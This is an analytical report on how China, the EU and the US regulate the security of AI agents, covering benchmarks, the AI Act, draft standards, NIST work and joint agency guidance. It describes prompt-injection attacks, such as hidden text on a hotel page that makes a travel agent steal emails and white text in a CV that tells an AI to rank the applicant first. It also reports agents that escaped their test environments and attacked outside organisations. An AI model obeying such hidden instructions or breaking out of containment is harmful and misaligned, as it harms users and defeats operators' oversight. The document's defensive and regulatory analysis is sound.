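An agent can fail important tests and still have a high average score. For example, an agent might score zero on handing large transfers to a human, emergency shutdown, credential security and log retention, and 90 on the other 51 metrics. With equal weights, its final score would be about 84, which is in the low-risk band. Han and colleagues also require a low-risk agent to have no medium- or high-risk defects, so a strict tester could still deny it a low-risk rating. But the grading rules don't specify which failures count as high risk,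 or what happens when the score and the defects indicate different risk levels.

The weights are also a problem because testers may adjust them to the type of agent, the business setting and other factors. An agent that scores 50 on interactions and 90 on each of the other three groups gets 80 with equal weights and counts as low risk. If another tester weights interactions at 40% and each other group at 20%, the same agent gets 74 and counts as medium risk. Adjustable weights may help a company choose between products, but if the score determines who may legally sell an agent, every tester needs to reach the same result.

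Several metrics would work better as separate pass-or-fail rules.

| Metric | Test in the benchmark | What a legal rule would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover of high-risk operations | Trigger a large transfer and see whether the agent pauses and hands over control | The amount that counts as large |
| Emergency shutdown | Stop the agent remotely and as the user, then look for processes still running | A time limit |
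| Permission limits | Give the agent read-only access, then request a change or a deletion | Very little, since the request simply has to fail |
| Isolation | Try to read system files, reach outside networks and start endless processes | A list of what the agent may reach |
| Credentials | Search settings and logs for unprotected keys, and look for permanent ones | An exception for services that can't issue temporary credentials |
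| Log retention | Check for encryption, protection against tampering and at least six months of storage | The fields each entry has to contain |

The six-month period is especially likely to be kept, because the Cybersecurity Law already sets that minimum for network logs. A single violation of the takeover rule should be enough to fail a product, but in the benchmark, an agent that lets through one large transfer in 100 still scores 99.

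The metric for indirect injection uses almost the same method as the hotel attack. The tester builds web pages with instructions hidden in comments or transparent text and has the agent read them. Like a compulsory red-team score, the metric would be a poor legal requirement, because the result depends on which attacks the tester chooses. The metrics for false statements and bias have a similar problem, and they fit less well in a standard on basic security.

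### Who should carry the duties

A mandatory standard also has to specify who must meet its requirements, and Chinese experts disagree about how widely to spread them. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, published in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026, Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, argues that the older approach of placing most duties on developers and service providers no longer works. They were given those duties because they had the most control, but a user may grant an agent far too much access or remove the provider's restrictions, and a stranger may plant malicious text on a page the agent reads.

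Zhao Jingwu proposes extending security duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, according to how much each actually controls the risk in a particular case. None could avoid these duties by arguing that technology is neutral or that no better defence existed. Because many users don't understand what a permission allows, providers would have to explain its purpose and risks in simple terms. Logs and audits of the agent's behaviour would help show who caused any harm.

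That approach is better suited to a court reviewing an incident than to a standard. The provider of the travel assistant needs to know before launch whether it is responsible for the approval screen, and it can't determine that from "actual control in the particular case". The Standardization Law also limits how widely the planned standard can assign duties. Its ban applies to producing, selling, importing and providing, so it covers the provider and perhaps a deployer that offers the agent to the public. Duties on an employee who clicks "allow" too readily would need another legal basis.

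Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, proposes a division that would be easier to write into a standard. He wants clear boundaries between duties in development, deployment and operation, with stricter management of high-risk agents, according to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026). The engineer Wu Hequan instead divides the work by time, with checks before an agent acts, audits of its behaviour while it runs, and tracing and evidence afterwards, according to Cui's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Neither proposal specifies who pays when several parties contributed to a loss.

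In November 2026 twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pledge with eight measures. They promise systems to monitor agents and cut them off when something goes wrong, and will "strive to ensure" that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. The drafters of the mandatory standard can't use that wording, because a tester can't verify how hard a company tried. They would have to require something like a list of approved components, block agents from loading anything else, and decide whether the agent provider or the platform that distributes the plug-ins must maintain the list.

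## Security requirements for agents in European Union law

The EU divides its requirements for agents between a law and a set of standards, whereas China plans to put its requirements into a standard that binds companies directly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding but mostly describes the results companies have to achieve. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail, and companies can follow them to gain a presumption of conformity with the Act. Most of those standards are late, so in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main security duties. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software products and applies to many agents that the AI Act hardly regulates.

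### Duties depend on use, not autonomy

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes this as a deliberate decision to regulate AI systems rather than particular designs. Agents fit the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers "varying levels of autonomy". However, the strict duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement.

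An agent can therefore work entirely alone and have few duties, or ask permission at every step and have many.

| Agent | Autonomy | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that books and pays without asking | High | No |
| Recruitment agent that ranks applicants, with a person approving each step | Low | Yes |
| Recruitment agent that only finds free times for interviews | High | Probably not, because the task is narrow and procedural |
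| Travel assistant that also rates employees' conduct on trips for their employer | High | Yes, because it evaluates workers |

The provider of the scheduling agent would have to document why the agent isn't high-risk, and couldn't use the exception for narrow tasks if the agent profiles people. The travel assistant's provider mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

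This approach gives too little weight to what an agent can do. Annex III has no entry for agents that can move money or send confidential data, so the hotel attack could cost a thousand users their deposits without making the assistant high-risk.

It also suits specialised products better than general ones. Suppose an employer tells the travel assistant, which can already read the mailbox, to sort incoming job applications. This changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, so the employer takes on the provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Most providers of general agents will probably include that prohibition in their terms, which would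 leave the employer responsible for a system it can't inspect. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also address interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

### Logging, oversight and cybersecurity

For high-risk systems, the Act's requirements all contain words that leave the choice of safeguard open.

| Duty | Who | Requirement | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|
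| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | "to the extent such logs are under their control" |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively and stop it | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" |
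| Assigning overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | Choose people who can do the job | "necessary competence, training and authority" |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | The system resists outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |

Article 15 covers outsiders' attempts to alter an agent's output, but the Act requires measures against such attempts only "where appropriate". For example, Article 15 applies when a job applicant hides white text in a CV instructing any AI system to rank them first. One provider of a recruitment agent might delete all invisible text before the model reads the CV, while another might rely on a classifier that a determined applicant could get past. The Act gives no test for deciding whether either provider has done enough.

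Article 12 also leaves open what a log must contain. The Act lists minimum contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for agents, so the recruitment agent's provider could record that the agent ranked a CV but not the text that the model read. An investigator would then not find the white paragraph.

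The phrase "under their control" also matters because several companies may hold parts of an agent's record. An employer that rents the agent online may have no logs of its own, and the mail service's record of a rejection letter may fall outside the duties of both the employer and the provider.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to override or reverse the agent's output. Nobody can reverse a rejection email once an applicant has read it, so a careful provider would hold these emails for approval, although the Act doesn't specifically require this. The system must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An assessor could test this awareness indirectly by inserting some obviously wrong applicant rankings and counting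 how many the overseers catch.

Six safeguards have the strongest case for being mandatory: scoped credentials, default denial, isolation, approval, a stop function and logs. The Act names only a stop function and logs. A provider may need the other four to achieve the required level of cybersecurity, but that depends on its own risk assessment or on a standard.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

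The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard for Article 15(5), which covers cybersecurity. Their May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is usually called prEN 18282. In its scope, they repeat much of the article's wording, including "where appropriate", but also promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a particular solution is adequate.

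The draft sorts measures into the five groups that Article 15(5) names. For the CV attack, they could look like this.

| Group | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from working | Delete invisible text before the model reads the CV |
| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Flag a CV whose rank changes when the software removes its formatting |
| Respond | Act on the attack | Suspend the ranking and send the CV to a person |
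| Resolve | Remove the weakness | Repair the filter and rank the affected applicants again |
| Control | Limit the consequences | Block rejection emails until a person approves them |

The control group is especially useful for agents because it can include safeguards that still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

One chapter applies these groups to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate subclauses for each. Threats to generative models get only clause 10.6, which has no subclauses and takes up about a page at most, too little for detailed requirements in all five groups. The free sample ends before this chapter, and DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft from €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A small provider therefore has to pay to find out whether clause 10.6 contains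 any mandatory requirement on prompt injection.

An assessor might also be able to apply the fuller clause on adversarial attacks and evasion. The draft defines indirect prompt injection, and it defines model evasion as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which is broad enough to include the CV attack. But it describes an adversarial example as a small change to a normal input, which fits a doctored image better than a paragraph of instructions.

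The bigger problem for agents may be the draft's scope, which covers only "AI-specific" cybersecurity and leaves conventional security of the supporting infrastructure to other standards. Prompt injection is specific to AI, but many of the best defences, such as narrow credentials and network isolation, are conventional. If the final standard doesn't clearly state that defending against prompt injection includes these measures, a provider could comply by using filters and adversarial training while still giving the agent credentials for every system.

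Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 drafts, are more optimistic. They argue that a standard for Article 15 must address where an agent's privileges are enforced, and that the limits should be enforced outside the generative model. They also report that the draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. However, they present their expectations of unpublished standards as inferences from the Act, not as reports of the standards' text.

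The chapter on verification and testing has headings for the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and the events that trigger testing during a system's life. This goes well beyond the testing provisions in ETSI's EN 304 223. The experiments with adaptive attackers showed that what the attacker is assumed to know can determine a test's result. Acceptance criteria are less useful if each provider sets its own, because two recruitment agents could then both pass even though one follows instructions in ten times as many hostile CVs as the other.

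The introduction also allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. An inspector can check that justification, but may do so long after the agent goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometrics may require an outside assessor, so the recruitment agent's provider assesses its own product.

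Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. A company needs the annex to work out how far the presumption of conformity extends, although the annex itself contains no safeguards. The European Commission's standardisation request confines the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Meeting prEN 18282 would therefore not create a presumption of conformity for a recruitment agent's logs or human oversight, which are covered by another draft, prEN 18229-1.

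### Duties may still arrive before the standards

Nannini and colleagues warned in April 2026 that companies would have to comply with the Act from the dates it sets, even without finished standards or official guidance on agents. In July the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties, citing delays with standards and national authorities. The Commission had proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The adopted text has only fixed dates, so companies could still have to comply before the standards and guidance are ready.

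| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment (previously August 2026) |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
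| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The draft standard prEN 18282 went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 12 January 2027, according to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The German part of the enquiry closed on 15 July. No result seems to have appeared by early December, and the draft is not yet a European Standard or a harmonised standard.

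CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows six of the most delayed drafts, probably including prEN 18282, to skip the final vote if they pass their enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version. The first edition could therefore appear without more detail on generative models, even if national bodies objected this summer that one page was too little.

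The last step took 94 days for EN 18286, the quality management standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced as the first standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. If prEN 18282 appears on 12 January 2027 and takes as long, companies will be able to use it as a harmonised standard by mid-April, about seven and a half months before the recruitment duties start. But the draft reached its enquiry 253 days after the due date in the catalogue. A second delay of that length would postpone the presumption of conformity until about Christmas 2027, three weeks after the duties begin. Other drafts are further behind. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the risk management draft was still in its German enquiry until 11 November.

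Companies can also delay the new duties by releasing a product early. A provider that lawfully puts the first copy of a recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage improvements. For example, separating the agent's planning from the CVs it reads would make it safer, but might count as a significant change and make every duty apply at once.

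### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software that connects to a device or network. Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how a company supplies the agent rather than what the agent is for.

| How the agent reaches its users | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A phone app that relies on the provider's own servers | Yes, including the servers the app needs to work |
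| A website, with nothing to install | Generally not |
| A tool that a bank builds for its own staff | No, because the bank doesn't place it on the market |
| Free open-source code published outside any business activity | No |

Some products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and cars, are also exempt. The Act would cover the travel assistant as an app but probably not as a website, even though the hotel attack works equally well on both. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, although other EU cybersecurity rules cover some cloud companies.

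From December 2027, manufacturers of covered products will have to control access, limit the routes open to attackers and, unless the user opts out, record relevant internal activity. These duties are closer to the safeguards that agents need than anything in the AI Act, and they will apply to the travel assistant even though it isn't high-risk. But they are general, and many apply only if the manufacturer's own risk assessment finds them applicable.

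One requirement is that providers sell the product without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Like ETSI's "withstand" clause, this would ban every agent that opens web pages if read literally. A more workable reading would cover only specific weaknesses the provider can fix, such as a mail tool that accepts any address or a `ping` command that runs without approval.

Manufacturers also have to provide free security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. An agent provider that rents its model may have trouble meeting this requirement, because the model's developer could withdraw it after a year or two. The provider would then have to retest the agent with the replacement model.

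The reporting rules already apply, including to products sold before they took effect. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If an employer shows the travel assistant's provider the log of the email theft at 10:00 on a Monday, and the theft exploited a vulnerability in the product, the warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 10:00 on Thursday. It isn't clear whether one more successful prompt injection counts as a new vulnerability. Treating each attack page as a new vulnerability would flood the authorities with reports, but if all of them were grouped together, most providers would never report anything useful.

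A recruitment agent sold as an app comes under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Omnibus repeats a rule that a high-risk system can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer's declaration must also show the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires, so ordinary software security won't be enough if the agent obeys hidden text in CVs. The standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act are also unfinished. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 40000-1-1*, even the vocabulary standard was still a draft in June, with publication planned for 6 December 2026.

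### Must a provider track how its agent changes?

An agent can change after release without anyone installing a new version. It may store memories of past tasks, adjust to feedback, or depend on a model that another company updates. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its drift is untraceable.

The Act's text gives this argument considerable support:

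1. A conformity assessment covers the system that the provider assessed. After a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.
2. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.
3. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify situations that may lead to such a modification, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life.
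4. A provider that can't trace changes can't tell whether its assessment is still valid, or show that the agent still performs as it should.

Suppose the recruitment agent remembers which candidates its users invited to interview. At launch it shortlists 30 of 100 applicants who have taken a career break, and six months later it shortlists 18 of 100. The provider has changed nothing, but the agent may now be discriminating against people who took time off to raise children. If the log includes the agent's memory at each decision, an investigator could find the cause.

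The Act allows a provider to plan for learning in its first assessment, so that the planned changes don't trigger a new one. A provider that designed its agent to learn each employer's preferences may therefore not need a new assessment. But the agent must still meet the other requirements after it has learned, so the provider needs to know what the agent has learned. Article 15 also specifically requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system's later decisions.

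The logging rule in Article 12 requires only that the system can record relevant events, so a duty to check regularly is harder to derive from that rule alone. That duty comes from Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance after release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this monitoring, only three months before the recruitment duties start.

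Neither article specifies how large a change a provider must be able to detect. Small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 different applicants in each sample, a fall from 30% to 18% is about the smallest that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 in each, a fall from 30% to 26% would be enough. A small provider might therefore keep perfect logs and still miss a serious drift. It could detect smaller changes by giving each month's agent the same set of test applications, since any difference would then come from the agent rather than the applicants.

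The argument therefore holds for high-risk agents, in the sense that the provider must be able to establish what changed and when. It doesn't apply to the travel assistant, which has no conformity assessment to invalidate. For all agents, Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An inventory is sensible even where the law doesn't require one, because it would show if someone had started giving the travel assistant job applications.

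### Agents that left their test environments

The first test of the EU's enforcement powers concerns two incidents involving agents that weren't on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

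*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

The inquiries rest on the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which already apply, and not on its duties for high-risk systems. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used in "research, development or prototyping activities".

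The Commission has some good counterarguments. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. That wording would have little purpose if all development were exempt. The exemption is also weaker if a company was testing a model it already sold. Andrš (2026) argues more broadly in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models never released to the public may fall under the Act.

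The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption, but this probably helps the Commission less than it seems to. The phrase refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company planned to test its agents on other organisations' computers.

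## Voluntary guidance in the United States and allied countries

The European Commission may open formal investigations into agents that escaped during tests. US agencies have instead published voluntary advice on preventing and handling such incidents. Most American guidance on agents is also voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law unless a contract, a regulator or a government buyer makes part of it compulsory.

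### NIST's agent initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, is mainly concerned with adoption. NIST fears that people won't use agents they can't trust, or agents that can't work with other companies' systems. The initiative has three strands:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and promotes American positions in international standards bodies.
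- **Open protocols.** NIST tries to remove barriers that stop agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations that could help buyers compare products.

According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative's first strand will produce "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization". These guidelines would bind someone only if an industry body turned them into a standard and a law or contract then required that standard.

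Much of what NIST has published since February describes the problem. It has summarised the replies to its request for information and posted two articles on agent identity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop about AI incidents. The report covers both gaps in preparedness and plans to update NIST's incident response guidelines. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) presents a draft classification of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

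The "SI" in recent titles stands for "super intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with this one, and federal agencies now use it for ordinary AI too.

### Overlays for agents are still missing

The NIST project most likely to produce detailed requirements is its work on control overlays for AI systems, which began before the initiative. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. The controls are general measures such as restricting access or keeping logs. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents could apply the general control on least privilege by requiring, for example, that the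 travel assistant's mail credential expire once the assistant has booked the trip.

NIST proposed overlays for both single agents and multi-agent systems in August 2025. It plans to cover both in the last of five volumes, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). NIST intended to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. But when it last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, the page offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The final overlay for agents may therefore arrive no sooner than China's mandatory standard, which is due in late December 2027.

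The overlays will also be optional. NIST has told organisations they can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

The most specific American text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises its ten practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

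The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to deployers. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The definition covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but not the theft of emails through a hidden paragraph on a hotel page.

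Several of the practices would still help against both. NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, and sending permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend discarding infrastructure after a single use, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for a later run. They advise developers to design controls on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

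### What the six cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from the Australian, American, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies. The original edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is for a wider audience of organisations that build, sell or use agents. It contains more than 100 recommended practices, including versions of all six safeguards with the strongest case for being mandatory. The October practices overlap with much of this advice.

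| Safeguard | Joint guidance, May | Key practices, October |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | Minimum privileges for the task, and credentials that expire when the job is complete | Access only to what the intended tasks need |
| Default denial | Only approved tools and versions | Only approved network destinations, where possible |
| Isolation | Separate high-risk agents, and give agents no write access to logs | Single-use infrastructure, where possible |
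| Human approval | Required before high-impact actions, with people deciding when it applies | A policy that sets responses to defined scenarios in advance |
| Stop function | Interruption while a task is running | Ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly |
| Logs | Records of tool use, decisions and changes of privilege | Evidence collected, kept and analysed |

The agencies list nearly all the safeguards in the joint guidance under the heading "Recommended best practices" and attach no penalty to omitting any of them. Yet in their conclusion they describe governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". They also include a disclaimer that the material is general and isn't legal advice. They don't rank the practices, so a company that adopts only some of them could choose the easiest.

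The agencies give stricter advice on where to use agents. They say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's later edition adds that organisations should adopt agents "cautiously". The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent or could be cut instead.

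Taken literally, this limit rules out the travel assistant, which reads a confidential mailbox and spends money. The employer could still use a version that compares hotels for dates the traveller types in and leaves payment to the traveller. But the same guidance describes agents already used in defence and critical infrastructure, and recommends approval steps for deleting critical records. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to ignore the limit, and have written safeguards for those that do.

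Singapore's framework of January 2026 is also voluntary, and many of its safeguards are similar, such as minimum access and human approval for irreversible actions. It groups its advice into assessing and limiting risk beforehand, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls and helping users act responsibly. The main difference is that it has no general rule restricting agents to low-risk tasks. Organisations are supposed to weigh the risk of each use and set limits to match, so an employer could deploy the travel assistant with a small payment limit and access to one mail folder. This advice is more realistic for companies that will use agents anyway, but it depends more on their own judgement of risk.

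### How least privilege becomes an obligation

One example in the joint guidance shows why least privilege matters. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every request comes from a trusted agent.

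Nothing in the guidance obliges the company to narrow that access. If the company were a federal agency or one of its suppliers, the same advice could reach it with legal force:

1. The October practices recommend limiting an agent's access, and link this to an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, another voluntary document.
2. SP 800-53 contains a matching control, AC-6, on least privilege. It covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits AI agents although NIST wrote it with ordinary software in mind.
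3. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a mandatory NIST standard, FIPS 200, oblige federal agencies to apply controls from SP 800-53. The more harm a security failure could do, the more controls an agency needs. AC-6 is in the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but not in the one for low-impact systems.
4. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, has traditionally applied these baselines to companies that sell such services to agencies, with an independent assessor checking the controls.

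Suppose a federal agency wants to rent the travel assistant for 5,000 employees and rates it as a moderate-impact system. Under that baseline, the provider would have to show an assessor how it limits the assistant's access. A private employer could rent the same product without asking for this evidence, though it might still benefit from the limits if the provider sells everyone the same version.

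The obligation in AC-6 is also vague, because it allows the access necessary for "assigned organizational tasks", a phrase as open to interpretation as ETSI's permissions clause. An overlay for agents could fix this by tying each credential to one task, but it would be binding only if an agency or FedRAMP required it.

Defence contractors face a similar duty inside their own companies. Pentagon contracts require those that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, which also includes least privilege. If a contractor gave an agent access to that information, the agent would have to be counted as part of the system that the contractor must protect.

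CISA has more direct power because it can issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies, but it has recently preferred to give advice. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA responded to intrusions in government and critical infrastructure with guidance that urges tighter access controls and advance authorisation. The guidance is for organisations defending themselves against AI-driven attacks, not for companies that sell agents.

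### Binding rules and new considerations in finance

FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, released its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. Rhodes and Kang note that the report's new section on generative AI is the first to discuss supervision, records, testing and monitoring for agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The section offers points for firms to consider alongside rules that already bind them, but FINRA's oversight reports don't create new legal requirements.

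| Subject | Existing binding rule | New consideration for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | FINRA Rule 3110: have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance | Where to put a human in the loop |
| Testing | FINRA Rule 3120: test supervisory procedures and report to senior management at least once a year | How to monitor an agent's access and its handling of data |
| Records | FINRA Rule 4511 and SEC Rule 17a-4: keep required records for set periods and in a suitable form | How to track an agent's actions and decisions |
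| Limits on action | No rule specific to agents | How to restrict what an agent can do |

A firm whose agent emails clients must already supervise and keep those emails. Rule 17a-4 also comes close to requiring tamper evidence, because a firm must either store electronic records so that nobody can rewrite them or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the original. It is less clear whether the firm must keep the agent's tool calls, such as a request for a web page it read before writing to the client.

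FINRA's "considerations" are not binding, but a firm that supervises an agent badly can violate Rule 3110. If an agent with no limits makes unauthorised trades, FINRA could ask whether a system without any approval step was "reasonably designed", and FINRA's own report would make it hard for the firm to argue that the problem was unforeseen. Firms are therefore under pressure to adopt safeguards, though the rule doesn't specify which ones.

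### No statute written for agents

No federal or state law in force in early December 2026 appears to set runtime security requirements specifically for AI agents, and no prominent bill seems to be devoted to them. State legislators alone introduce hundreds of AI bills a year, so a little-known proposal may exist.

State laws on AI safety have mostly addressed catastrophic risk rather than the security of agents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) finds that recent state legislation is converging on frontier safety policies, in which developers of the most powerful models explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to publish such a policy and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require an agent to ask for approval before making a payment, and it doesn't cover a company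 that rents a model for its travel assistant.

Congress has come closest to mandating technical requirements through defence procurement. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it to contractors. The act lets the Pentagon decide whether the framework includes runtime safeguards.

General laws can still apply. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule makes least privilege a legal requirement for mortgage brokers, non-bank lenders and similar companies, which must limit authorised users to the customer information they need. However, the rule describes authorised users as people, and it is uncertain how it applies to an AI agent with its own account.

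The US administration has shown little interest in new mandates. At the September launch of an accord with AI companies, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### What voluntary guidance can and cannot do

Speed is one reason to keep guidance voluntary. The October practices appeared about three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and few legislatures could have acted as quickly. But voluntary guidance is not reliably fast. Sixteen months after the concept paper for the overlays, NIST had not published a draft for agents.

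Voluntary guidance also makes it easier for agencies to use what companies know. Providers usually learn of new attacks before officials do, and they may speak more openly about a failed safeguard to an agency that can't fine them. More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere took part in NIST's May workshop on incidents.

The joint guidance contains a long list of practices, some better supported than others. There is good evidence for narrow credentials, but giving agents trust scores or having a second agent check each new task against policy is more speculative. Because the guidance is voluntary, providers can experiment with these practices and drop any that fail, at little cost. If a law required all of them, providers would have to keep paying for the ones that failed.

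The main objection to voluntary guidance is that only careful companies follow it. There is little direct evidence on how many providers follow these documents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no public information on outside testing. Some of those developers may test thoroughly and keep the results private, but their customers can't tell. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, also considers few organisations ready to respond to AI failures, though its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) was promoting its own remedy.

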